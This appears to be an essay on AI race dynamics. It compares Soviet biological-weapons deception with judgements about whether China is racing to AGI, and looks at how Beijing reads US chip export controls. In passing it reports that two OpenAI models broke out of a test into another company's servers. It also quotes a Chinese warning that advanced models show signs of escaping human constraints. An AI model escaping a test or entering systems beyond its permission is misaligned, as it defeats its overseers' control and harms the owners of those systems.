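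Soviet officials also judged American behaviour by the standards of their own system. In 1970 a US Army journal published a doctor's speculations about future biological weapons. A Soviet military journal would seldom have printed such an article without official approval, and Zilinskas thinks Soviet officers probably assumed the American article had official approval too.

Some Soviet suspicions were justified. In 1975 a Senate investigation revealed that the CIA had kept a small stock of germs and toxins in violation of Nixon's order. Wampler lists this among the reasons the Soviets suspected that the United States had never stopped its biological weapons program. But the discovery came too late to explain the Soviet decision of 1971, so it can only have strengthened an existing suspicion.

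### A deception that contradicted the president

From 1965, the FBI and the Army fed Soviet intelligence misleading information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell the Soviet Union, falsely, that the United States was cheating by running a covert weapons programme. Leitenberg reports that other agencies did not know about this. The National Security Council and the CIA found out in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. One channel was Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence general secretly working for the Americans. In *Polyakov's Run* (2000), Raymond Garthoff, a former intelligence analyst, considered whether the deception had been too clever.

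The timing suggests that the deception operation could have contributed to the Soviet expansion, which Soviet leaders approved at the end of 1971, a few months after the last false messages. In their 2012 history, Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the operation "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief. The Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes a stronger passage from them, saying the operation "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax.

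Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both statements could be true if the deception enlarged one part of a programme that Soviet leaders would have expanded anyway. Leitenberg relied on interviews with former officials and scientists, and on Central Committee papers that never mention the American messages. But the papers date from 1986 to 1992, so the omission proves little about a decision made in 1971. Zilinskas also notes that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know how the top leaders had decided. The Soviet records from that time are still secret.

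### Disbelief or opportunism

There is good evidence of opportunism. Zilinskas reasons that the heads of Soviet intelligence must have seen enough raw reports to know that the United States had closed its programme. Military intelligence often exaggerated American strength, which helped the armed forces get money for the weapons they wanted. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that "We communists have to string along with the capitalists for a while", but that large military programmes would continue. The Soviet programme had also begun when no other country had one, and many of its scientists thought the weapons were meant for China. Leitenberg adds that between 1971 and 1992 Soviet intelligence never found a site in the United States where the supposed work was being done. If fear of that work had been the main motive, enthusiasm for the Soviet programme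 should have faded over those years.

Yet the fear had some basis. Garthoff traced a secret decree of August 1967 ordering Soviet preparations to match American chemical and biological weapons, which did exist at the time. Soviet commanders had a deep faith in American technology and were used to copying it. An officer who had heard for years about a successful American programme could sincerely doubt a speech announcing its end.

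Different people most likely had different motives. Many scientists and officers probably believed what the KGB told them, while Ovchinnikov and Smirnov had reasons to expand the programme whether they believed it or not. Brezhnev's Politburo usually left weapons decisions to the defence ministry and seldom examined its claims about foreign threats.

If the deception about the American programme did serious harm, it was probably by influencing arguments inside the Soviet defence ministry. Some officials there already thought biological weapons were pointless for a country with so many nuclear ones. Nixon's decision should have helped their case, since the Americans had reached the same conclusion, but reports that the Americans were secretly continuing would have undermined it.

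### How the truth came out

In 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 68 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The affected neighbourhood was downwind of a military biological facility, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Alibek later confirmed that the facility had accidentally released the spores. Even in 1998, the general who had headed the programme's military branch still denied it. He suggested that the spores came from infected cattle burned at a brick factory, and said his computer analysis pointed to sabotage intended to discredit the base. Western governments suspected the truth in 1979, but the treaty gave them no right to inspect the facility.

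Better evidence came in late October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's leading institutes, defected to Britain and described the whole system. The following May the American and British ambassadors protested to the Soviet government. Hoffman (2010) published Soviet documents from this period in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, which show why the government did not confess. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry had suggested exchanging some information with the Americans about Sverdlovsk. The defence minister objected that this would contradict Soviet claims never to have had biological weapons, and the Foreign Ministry backed down. That August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, assured his American counterpart that "We have no biological weapons". When Western experts visited several sites in January 1991, their hosts hid what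 they could, but the experts left more suspicious than before.

Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first post-Soviet president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, and he promised to abolish it. Leitenberg points out that he did not remove the officers who had run it. In September 1992 Russia agreed to open its military laboratories to American and British visitors, but talks on arranging the visits collapsed in 1996 and the laboratories stayed closed. After Vladimir Putin became acting president at the end of 1999, Russia withdrew Yeltsin's admission and again claimed that all the research had been defensive.

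### Why the cheating did not defeat the United States

The United States gave up biological weapons but kept its nuclear deterrent and its defensive research. The Soviet programme was less of a threat to the United States than one might infer from the size of its workforce. Leitenberg found that the delivery systems the Soviet military produced could reach Alaska but not the rest of the continental United States, and he saw no evidence of a biological warhead for intercontinental missiles. Secrecy also made the weapons less useful, because a country cannot deter or intimidate anyone with weapons it denies having. The programme was still running when the Soviet Union collapsed.

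America's allies were less safe because Europe was within reach, and Zilinskas judges that every NATO country was poorly prepared for a biological attack. The broken promise did little damage partly because the two sides never went to war. Even so, Nixon's decision was the kind of policy Jervis recommended, because the United States could withstand being cheated.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

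Stopping work on AGI might be too dangerous for a country. Nixon gave up a weapon with little military value, whereas AGI could be very valuable. If a rival's superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent, the country that stopped would have no protection. The comparison is more encouraging for someone who doubts that anyone could control superintelligence. Nixon considered germ weapons too uncontrollable to keep, whatever Moscow did, and a government could reach the same conclusion about superintelligence.

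Giving up AGI would also cost far more money than giving up biological weapons, which have no customers, because AGI would have a vast market. The lost income would make a company's restraint harder to sustain, but it would give rivals more reason to believe it. A commercial market would also make military intentions easier to hide. Biopreparat had to disguise weapons research as medicine, while a developer could openly build AGI to sell and find military uses for it later. A treaty like the Biological Weapons Convention, which permits or forbids the same work according to its purpose, would therefore be a poor model for AI. Limits on computing power or on what a system can do would not require anyone to guess the developer's intentions.

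Such limits might be easier to check than the ban on biological weapons, because Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to need enormous data centres that satellites can see. But Biopreparat's institutes were visible too, and Moscow hid the work inside them. A satellite photograph of a data centre likewise doesn't show whether its chips are training a more powerful model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would have to examine the computing itself, and they would need the right to do so from the start to avoid a repeat of the Biological Weapons Convention, which had been in force for more than fourteen years before Pasechnik defected.

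## How Washington judges whether China is racing to AGI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to build AGI. The commission listed this first among the recommendations in its annual report. One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI".

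Many Americans who work on AI assume that China won't slow its AI development. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears: AI development ought to slow down, but America can't slow down unless China does, and China won't. He adds that people who defend American strategy this way often begin by admitting that they are not China experts.

### What the commission knew

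The journalist Garrison Lovely reported in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that he searched the commission's report for evidence behind Helberg's claim and found none. The report had 793 pages and 344 endnotes but mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. Helberg did not answer Lovely's request for comment.

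Lovely also doubted that the commissioners understood the technology. They referred to a product called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and described OpenAI, a company, as "a closed model". They defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans in every cognitive domain, then added that these systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. These are different goals, so Congress could not have used the definition to tell when the programme had succeeded.

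None of this shows that Helberg was wrong about China, and Lovely did not claim that it did. He argued that solid evidence, if it existed, belonged in the report. He compared the episode to the missile gap, and noted that OpenAI's chief lobbyist was already warning of a "compute gap". If anything, the commission had weaker evidence than American analysts had in 1957, since they had at least seen the Soviet Union test a missile.

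Other critics attacked the plan itself. In March 2025 the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and two co-authors argued that an American bid for sole control of superintelligence could provoke fierce retaliation from China, perhaps a cyberattack, according to Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*. In a reply to Lovely that Obsolete reprinted, the writer Gwern asked what the United States would do after winning. Gwern argued that an American success would show China that AGI was possible and give it every reason to start its own crash programme. The United States might then have a year's lead, but Gwern had seen no plan for using it.

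### The Chinese term for AGI

China's usual term for AGI is *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), and its English translations range from "artificial general intelligence" to "general-purpose AI". William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese science at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), consider the argument about translation a distraction. They told Kuo in an interview in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence* that the researcher Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the same idea that his colleague Ben Goertzel was popularising in English as AGI. In the thousands of Chinese documents on AI that their team has studied, writers use the two terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese.

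The sceptic in ChinaTalk's staged debate looks instead at how officials use the term AGI. The Politburo first used it at a meeting in the spring of 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. A couple of months later, an opinion article in People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, cited the meeting and explained that the term meant systems able to do several tasks, as opposed to specialised ones. When the industry ministry then offered funding for AGI, it grouped it with humanoid robots and the metaverse. The projects it described involved data centres with just 1,024 AI chips, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

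Hannas and Chang's evidence is most convincing about scientists, who took the term from a research field that was trying to match human intelligence. Officials may use it to mean chatbots. A Chinese plan that uses the term is therefore weak evidence of commitment unless it also describes a system with human-level abilities or funds the computing power to build one.

### Official plans

China's cabinet, the State Council, published its main AI plan in July 2017. The plan's best-known goal is to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also set a target of an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by that year, which Lovely converts to about $190 billion. In 2024 the data company Statista forecast a Chinese AI market of $155 billion for 2030 and an American one of $224 billion. The planners seem to have expected ordinary industrial growth, since anyone who expected AGI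 by 2030 would have expected a far larger industry.

In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025), Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, sees the plan as the start of a drive for AGI. Its research topics include mathematical models and theory for "general artificial intelligence", and Johnson says Beijing's ambition has grown since. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that scientists should venture into AI's uncharted zones and seek disruptive breakthroughs. In April 2025, three months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Xi urged the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. That August the State Council issued its "AI Plus" policy, which sets milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035 for spreading AI through science, industry, consumption and government. Johnson argues that the policy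 effectively made applied AGI a benchmark of national modernisation.

In *Does China care about AGI?*, Brookings Institution fellow Kyle Chan found one mention of AGI in the 2017 plan and none in "AI Plus" or the account of Xi's 2025 session. ChinaTalk's sceptic translates "AI Plus" as "AI + literally anything but AGI". Johnson answers that the Party's phrase "new generation AI" has covered general intelligence since 2017, so leaders can endorse AGI without naming it. But if using that phrase were enough to count as endorsing AGI, almost any Chinese AI policy would be an AGI policy, and no document could show that Beijing wanted something more modest.

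Johnson has firmer evidence from lower levels of government, where officials do name AGI. In 2020 the city of Beijing helped found the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, with support from two national ministries. In 2023 the city promised to pool computing power, fund research on large models and explore "new paths toward AGI". Anhui province had a three-year AGI plan, and a competition it co-hosted drew more than 300 teams. Shanghai followed in April 2025 with a programme that divided AGI into subfields such as embodied and brain-inspired intelligence. These programmes show that funding AGI had become respectable among Chinese officials. It is less clear from them what the officials expected AGI to do, because the uses they listed were mostly in areas such as medicine, city management and self-driving cars.

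In March 2026 China adopted a five-year plan that will guide policy until 2030. DigiChina's *Forum* on the plan points out that it is the first since the current kind of AI became popular and since the United States restricted exports of advanced chips. The plan includes the disputed term for AGI, but its main passage on AI calls for deepening "AI Plus" and for a revolutionary leap in productive forces. Yang Jianlei's *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026) ("What we need more as AI grows stronger"), published in June in the Party journal Hongqi Wengao, opens by quoting that passage. Yang sees AI as a tool of production and argues that people really want it to extend human abilities, not to be a separate mind.

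Yang's article would only partly reassure an American who feared a Chinese bid for superintelligence, because Yang also complains that China is used to following the West's breakthroughs and wants it to learn to lead. A government can aim for the best AI in the world without believing in AGI, but to Washington that may look much the same as pursuing AGI.

### Money, chips and the missing central project

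A government that believed AGI was near and decisive would probably concentrate its money. In early 2025 China was spending heavily on AI but spreading the money widely. ChinaTalk's believer cites a Bank of China programme worth 1 trillion yuan over five years, whose launch every major ministry attended. The sceptic replies that this comes to $28 billion a year, shared among chips, robotics, new materials and biomanufacturing, while Stargate, the American data-centre project, had a planned budget of $100 billion a year for computing power. China's earlier AI "megaproject" had cost about $300 million and turned out to be dozens of small research grants.

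Private spending was also lower in China than in America. Alibaba promised about $52 billion over three years, or $17.5 billion a year. In 2024, Amazon spent $77.8 billion, Microsoft $75.6 billion and Google $52.6 billion.

Those who believe China is racing blame American export controls for the gap, arguing that China would build enormous clusters if it had the chips. This is a serious objection, because low spending is weak evidence of China's intentions if it isn't allowed to buy what it wants. Sceptics reply that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but scattered them among small data centres that often stood idle. Beijing didn't gather them together, which would have been an obvious first step for a government in a race.

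CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* suggests that China might reach AGI by a different route from America's, either with better algorithms or by combining large models with agents that learn from their surroundings. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect AGI to come gradually, through robots and experience of the physical world. She suggests that both countries imagine the kind of AGI they are equipped to build, since China has factories and a shortage of chips while America has the opposite. An American analyst who counts only large computing clusters could therefore miss a real programme. But an analyst who allows for more routes to AGI is also more likely to see ordinary robotics research as part of a race.

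The comparison of budgets is now almost two years old. In June 2026 Yang still listed advanced training chips among China's main weaknesses, and in September Thompson reported that China remained significantly behind in computing power and data centres. China's priorities may have changed more than its computing capacity. In early 2025 ChinaTalk judged that the government treated AI as one of many major technologies. By September 2026 Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Thompson that AI was "far and away the technology they care the most about", though he thought leaders valued it mainly for what it could do for other industries.

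Nobody has publicly identified a central Chinese project to build AGI. According to Gwern's summary, the physicist Steve Hsu, who has long predicted that China would overtake the West in technology, met Chinese officials, investors and researchers in 2024 and came away convinced that no such project existed. He found them quietly confident that China could let the Americans make the breakthrough, catch up within a few years and sell the results more cheaply. One visitor's conversations could not have exposed a secret programme, and Western governments once missed a Soviet biological weapons programme with tens of thousands of employees. Hsu's account is more useful for explaining how Chinese leaders could take AI very seriously and still see no need to hurry than for ruling out a secret project.

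### What the laboratories want

Chinese AI companies talk about AGI much more freely than the government does. "Our destination is AGI," said Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek with money from his own investment firm. Thompson reports that a leaked transcript of a private investor meeting in May 2026 showed the same devotion. The head of Moonshot, another leading developer, has called AGI the only meaningful work of the next ten years. But opinions differ in China, as they do in America. Robin Li, who runs the search company Baidu, said that the most powerful AI was still far from AGI and that nobody knew how to get there.

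Alibaba raised its stated ambition during 2025. In February its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company's ultimate goal was AGI, which he described as AI with more than 80% of human capabilities. He reasoned that AGI would create the world's largest industry because wages make up half of global GDP. By September he was calling AGI a certainty and saying that "the ultimate goal is ASI", or artificial superintelligence.

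Johnson treats Wu's September remark as a sign that the Party-state now considers general intelligence attainable and necessary. That is a lot to infer from one executive's speech. Alibaba sells cloud computing and hopes its models will become the "Android for the AI era", so it benefits when customers expect AI to transform everything. Its spending is better evidence of its own commitment, since the three-year budget was larger than everything it had invested in the previous ten years. But most of the data centres in that budget would be just as useful to a company that only wanted to rent them out.

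In 2026 discussion turned to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Americans watch for this closely because it could take a developer quickly from AGI to superintelligence. In June, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) described how Chinese developers were pursuing it in the hope of closing the gap with the American company Anthropic. In September, 35 Chinese researchers set out five levels of self-improving AI, according to *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (The Rundown AI, 2026). *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that Tang Jie, a co-founder of the company Zhipu, or Z.ai, considers self-improvement a critical path to AGI, though one that would make human oversight harder.

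Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese companies were more serious about AGI and self-improvement than most observers believed, and called himself an outlier for thinking so. He added that these companies see themselves as fast followers and expect American companies to solve the hard problems of alignment and security first. If he is right, the Chinese companies are committed to reaching AGI but not necessarily to reaching it first, and they would have less reason to take risks to get there a few months sooner.

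### Two readings of the same evidence

The best argument that Beijing is committed to AGI also accounts for its interest in ordinary uses of AI. Johnson thinks the Party regards frontier research and adoption throughout the economy as parts of one strategy. Adoption brings growth and political support now, while research keeps open the possibility of an AGI that China controls. On this view, AI in Chinese factories isn't evidence against an AGI programme, because it helps to justify one. The scientific literature gives this view some support. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* examined papers published between 2018 and 2022 and found that most concerned routine applications, but a significant number dealt with technologies that could lead to AGI. It concluded that Chinese claims to be working towards AGI were genuine.

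This is good evidence that Chinese scientists want AGI and that the state pays some of them to pursue it. It doesn't show resolve, because a government that funds all promising science would also fund AGI research.

The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) reports that most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon. They saw current AI as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it, and the country's top leaders had not made AGI a national target. The leaders' more urgent problem was moving the economy away from low-cost exports, and AI in factories and offices could help with that. An essay in American Affairs warns Americans against assuming that China has settled for AI adoption because it can't compete at the frontier. Beijing may sincerely have concluded that most of the benefits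 lie in adoption.

Chinese regulation fits this reading. Baidu had a demo of its chatbot in March 2023, but it waited months for the government to finish its rules and grant a licence before releasing the chatbot to the public. A government in a desperate race would be unlikely to hold back a leading company like this, although it could restrict public access while letting the company train more powerful models.

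At a conference in Washington in 2025, an audience member asked why AI had not already done more to destabilise relations with China. He said that if he were Xi Jinping and heard what American companies were predicting, he would find the American lead almost intolerable. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* (2025) treats the question as a sign of how differently American and Chinese policymakers think about AI, since the Chinese care much more about near-term adoption. The questioner assumed that Xi shared American expectations about AGI, and if Xi doesn't, that would be enough to explain his calm.

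The two readings lead to different expectations about what an outsider should see.

| Indicator | If Beijing is committed to AGI | If Beijing puts adoption first | What analysts have found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official plans | Goals for what AI can do or how much computing power to build | Goals for the use of AI in industry and services | Mostly goals for use, with rare and undefined mentions of AGI |
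| Public money | Concentrated on a few leading developers | Spread over many sectors | Widely spread in early 2025 |
| Chips | Gathered into very large clusters | Scattered among companies and provinces | Scattered in early 2025, with export controls limiting supply |
| Regulation | Exceptions for leading developers | Licences even where they cause delay | Months of delay for public chatbots |
| Companies | State orders and funds behind their AGI goals | AGI goals of their own, while officials promote applications | Ambitious companies, with limited signs of state direction |

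Most of the findings fit a China focused on adopting AI better than one racing to AGI, but some are stronger evidence than others. The scattering of China's chips is informative because the government could have gathered them regardless of what America did. Low total spending is much weaker evidence because export controls would have held it down in either case. Official plans are also ambiguous because Beijing may be playing down larger aims.

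The evidence can also go out of date quickly. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) shows that Chinese policy has moved back and forth between promoting AI and controlling it as leaders changed their minds about the country's economy and technological standing. Leaders might also make a different choice about AGI when they are confident than when they are anxious.

### How DeepSeek changed American beliefs

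DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Many people considered it the first Chinese model that could compete with the best American ones, and the company had built it with far less computing power than Americans had thought necessary. President Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry.

Washington already believed in a race before R1 was released. Influential officials under President Biden had come to expect that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first to build it would gain lasting dominance, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. They had been using export controls on chips to slow China down, and the commission had published its recommendation two months before R1. R1 mainly changed the estimate of how far behind China was. It was much stronger evidence of a Chinese company's abilities than of the Chinese government's intentions.

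Many Americans took DeepSeek's success as evidence that China is racing to AGI. CSET's report on Wuhan lists confirmation of a race between the two countries to build AGI among the lessons of that success, and describes AGI as a goal that China's national government shares. Yet DeepSeek had no outside investors, and its founder had complained that Chinese financiers wanted quick profits. A state determined to reach AGI might have found and funded such a company earlier.

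R1 may still have made Chinese leaders more interested in AGI. Within weeks, Liang had met Premier Li Qiang and Xi. The Chinese investor Allen Zhu, who had called believers in AGI delusional a year before, said that DeepSeek was "almost making me believe in AGI". ChinaTalk's sceptic observes, however, that the most prestigious seats at Xi's meeting went to hardware makers such as Huawei and BYD, and that the government's work report that spring promoted AI-enabled phones and computers. Even so, the release that some American analysts took as proof of an existing state programme may have made such a programme more likely.

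After R1, the United States first tightened its limits on chip sales to China and then loosened them. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring licences to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. In July it agreed to let the sales resume and published a national AI plan entitled "Winning the Race". In December it decided to approve licences for the more powerful H200, a decision that Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, called "nuts" in the New York Times.

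R1 could be used to justify either tightening or loosening the export controls. A company that did so much with limited chips might do far more with better ones, which is a reason to withhold them. But R1's success also suggested that the controls were not working, and they were costing American firms a huge market. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent* gave another reason for the H200 decision, arguing that AI progress had plateaued and superintelligence was therefore not close enough to justify the lost sales. Progress in 2026 has contradicted the claim of a plateau. None of these measures can be traced to R1 alone, since the controls and the commercial pressure against them both predated it.

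### The *Qiushi* article on an "intelligence explosion"

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published a warning that AI could threaten human survival. The article, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), appeared under the name Qing Yuan, 青原 (2026). It said that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion". In English the phrase means a runaway process in which AI improves itself faster and faster. The Chinese phrase, *zhineng baofa*, is looser, and some Chinese readers understand it as a "burst" of intelligence, which might mean only rapid progress.

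*Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), reports that Matt Sheehan considers this warning the strongest language about a threat to humanity to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. The post also notes a more cautious interpretation, that the journal was giving its own view and not announcing a policy. The warning is one sentence in a long article, at the end of a list of cross-border dangers that includes faked recordings of politicians and attacks on water and power systems. Qing Yuan asks for better international rules but does not propose slowing AI development.

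The idea had already appeared in the official press. In February, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried an interview with the AI researcher Zeng Yi under the heading "Better slow than sorry". After OpenAI disclosed in July that two of its models had broken out of a test and into another company's servers, *Qiushi*'s website published a commentary on the incident, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"). In it, 钟言 (2026) observed that more and more people regarded loss of control as a real danger, and insisted that the right response was to speed up the governance of AI, and certainly not to refuse to develop it.

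The July commentary mostly attributed its alarming predictions to others, quoting the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk, and it also included a sceptic's view. In November the printed journal made the warning without attributing it to anyone, which is a small but real difference. The journal's website repeated the passage on 27 November in Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges global AI governance faces"), so the wording was evidently not a slip. The day before, People's Daily's *The intelligent economy* (2026) had celebrated AI as a new engine of China's development.

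American readers could use the article to support opposite conclusions. ChinaTalk's believer argued in 2025 that people don't worry about extinction from a technology they think impossible, so Chinese fears of catastrophe suggest that China takes AGI seriously. But those fears would also give Beijing a reason for restraint. An article doesn't commit Beijing to anything, though, and a government that was racing could publish one to encourage its rivals to slow down. That is less likely here because the article appeared in Chinese, in a journal written for Party officials. Similar language from the Politburo, or a rule limiting what Chinese companies could train, would be better evidence of a policy change.

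### The assessments of 2026

Confidence that China is not racing to AGI has declined. As late as April, Chan (2026) told a congressional committee that AGI was not Chinese policymakers' goal. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published in August by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, interprets the Chinese evidence in four ways and concludes that the truth is a messy combination of them: AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it isn't the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is for Silicon Valley, and it might never be. A month later, Thompson found that experts who had once been sure that China was uninterested in AGI were becoming less certain, largely because of what Chinese companies and researchers were saying.

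The companies' view of the technology may also be narrower than Washington's. The LessWrong post suggests that they have begun to take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence, though Wu's speech at Alibaba is an exception. A company that expects AGI to be a very profitable product has less reason to gamble on being first than one that expects it to decide who rules the world. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent holds something close to the second view. According to what Sheehan told Thompson, Bessent warned that if America lost AI to China, it would all be over, because a Chinese superintelligence could disable American cyber and nuclear forces. Sheehan added that nuclear security specialists find this claim very hard to believe.

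CNAS advises American officials to prepare for several possibilities at once. It recommends that they talk to China about AGI and develop better ways to track the chips and other resources used to build it. It also recommends that they rehearse when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from building AGI, and prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first.

Governments could respond differently to a verdict as mixed as CNAS's. A government that expected a race to be very dangerous would want to be fairly sure that Beijing was racing before joining in, and the evidence would probably not persuade it. One that saw less danger might decide to race after a few speeches about self-improving models.

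## How Beijing reads American ambitions

Beijing has made few official statements about its views on AGI, whereas Chinese analysts of the United States must sort through many conflicting ones. In January 2025, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group chaired by Eric Schmidt, published *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a memo to the president on how to win the AGI competition with China. The memo proposed programmes modelled on efforts like the Manhattan Project. Two months later, Schmidt himself argued against a Manhattan Project for AGI.

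Chinese scholars follow these debates directly. For example, Yuan Luming compiled a Chinese version of a RAND report on AGI strategy, and Fudan University in Shanghai published it. But a foreign reader can't easily tell which Americans speak for their government, so government decisions are better evidence of American ambitions, especially expensive ones such as the controls on chip exports.

### What chip controls tell a rival

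Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. In Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), Cai Cuihong of Fudan University writes that officials in Trump's first term acted against particular companies, such as Huawei. Biden's officials instead looked for what limits a country's AI, and restricted chipmaking equipment, software tools and the fast memory that AI chips need. Cai concludes that they were targeting the whole process by which China develops frontier AI. In the United States, CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* similarly argues that the controls are about the pursuit of advanced AI and not primarily about semiconductors.

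Chip controls slow a rival, and Beijing can also infer from them what Washington thinks is at stake. The signal is credible because the controls cost American companies sales. But they reveal more about how much Washington values computing power than about why it is withholding it. A government might restrict chips because it is racing to AGI, because it fears better Chinese weapons, or because it wants to protect its own industry.

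These two effects can work against each other, as the simple two-country game shows. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Beijing thinks building AGI first is worth 30 more than coming second, that accelerating would raise its chance of winning by 20 percentage points, and that a race would cost both countries 20. It will accelerate only if it is more than 70% sure that the United States is accelerating. Now suppose American controls halve the gain from accelerating to 10 points, but also lead Beijing to value the prize at 80. The threshold falls to 60%, so China is slower but more willing to race. If the controls had raised Beijing's estimate of the prize only to 50, the threshold would have risen to 75%, and China would have been less willing to race as well as slower. In practice, much depends on how valuable Chinese leaders thought AGI was before October 2022, because a government that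 already thought it decisive could learn little from the controls.

Washington has sometimes sent the opposite message. A Chinese analyst could reasonably have inferred from its December 2025 decision to license sales of the H200 chip that the United States was not preparing for a decisive race. Cai sees a more commercial and transactional style in Trump's second term, which would make any single decision a poor guide to American intentions.

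### The November 2026 rule

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best American chips could still rent time on them in data centres abroad. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a rule to restrict this, effective three days later. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to Chinese companies. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, would reach that threshold, and the largest American clusters contain vastly more chips than that.

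The announcement could easily alarm a Chinese reader. Its title referred to "American Super Intelligence Technology", and its text called the hardware "advanced super intelligence (SI) chips" (BIS, 2026). BIS also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the rule. By then, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had reportedly warned against losing AI to China. A reader who knew all this might conclude that Washington was trying to keep the means of building superintelligence for itself.

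The wording meant less than it seemed to, because on 29 September Trump had ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", on the grounds that "artificial" suggests something fake. 中国网's *中美AI "拐点"？* (2026) ("A turning point for AI in China and the US?") reproduces a programme in which Chinese state television explained this to its viewers. An analyst who had seen the programme would have discounted the title. However, Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) repeated the phrase without explaining it.

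The rule's timing also mattered. Xi and Trump had met in Washington in late September and agreed to hold AI talks in November. The rule came out that month, just as Trump was leaving for a summit in Shenzhen, according to National Business Daily. China's commerce ministry accused the United States of departing from the two leaders' consensus and threatened countermeasures, as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported. Beijing could conclude that Trump's assurances were insincere or that his officials were acting without him. The second explanation is harder to believe because the National Security Council directed the rule.

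### Containment under another name

Chinese officials publicly explain American policy as an attempt to hold China back. In response to the November rule, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the United States had overstretched the concept of national security and was "unjustifiably suppressing" China's high-tech industries. A month earlier, the commerce ministry had protested when Washington ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The ministries speak with more authority than any professor, but their statements reveal less about AGI because neither mentioned it. They would probably have said much the same whatever China's leaders privately believed.

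Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, links the controls to American talk of a race. In the centre's *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026) ("AI development, application and governance in China and the United States"), Xiao writes that a story about winning the AI race now dominates American policy debates. Officials increasingly justify export controls, investment limits and technology alliances as matters of national security. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao adds that such talk encourages policymakers to see even defensive measures as offensive. The centre has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks with the Brookings Institution since 2019, so Xiao knows the American arguments well but also has a professional interest in cooperation.

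The behaviour of American companies gives some support to the claim that talk of AGI is a pretext, though Xiao does not go as far as calling the fear of losing only an excuse. In Beijing Review's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), the foreign scholar Edemilson Paraná points out that OpenAI has cited competition with China when arguing for infrastructure and favourable policies. Transformer reports that Palantir and Scale AI, which also warned about China, won lucrative defence contracts.

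But companies can profit from a fear and still believe it. The H200 decision is also hard to reconcile with the pretext theory, because a government determined to suppress Chinese industry would have had good reason to refuse those sales.

### A bubble built on faith

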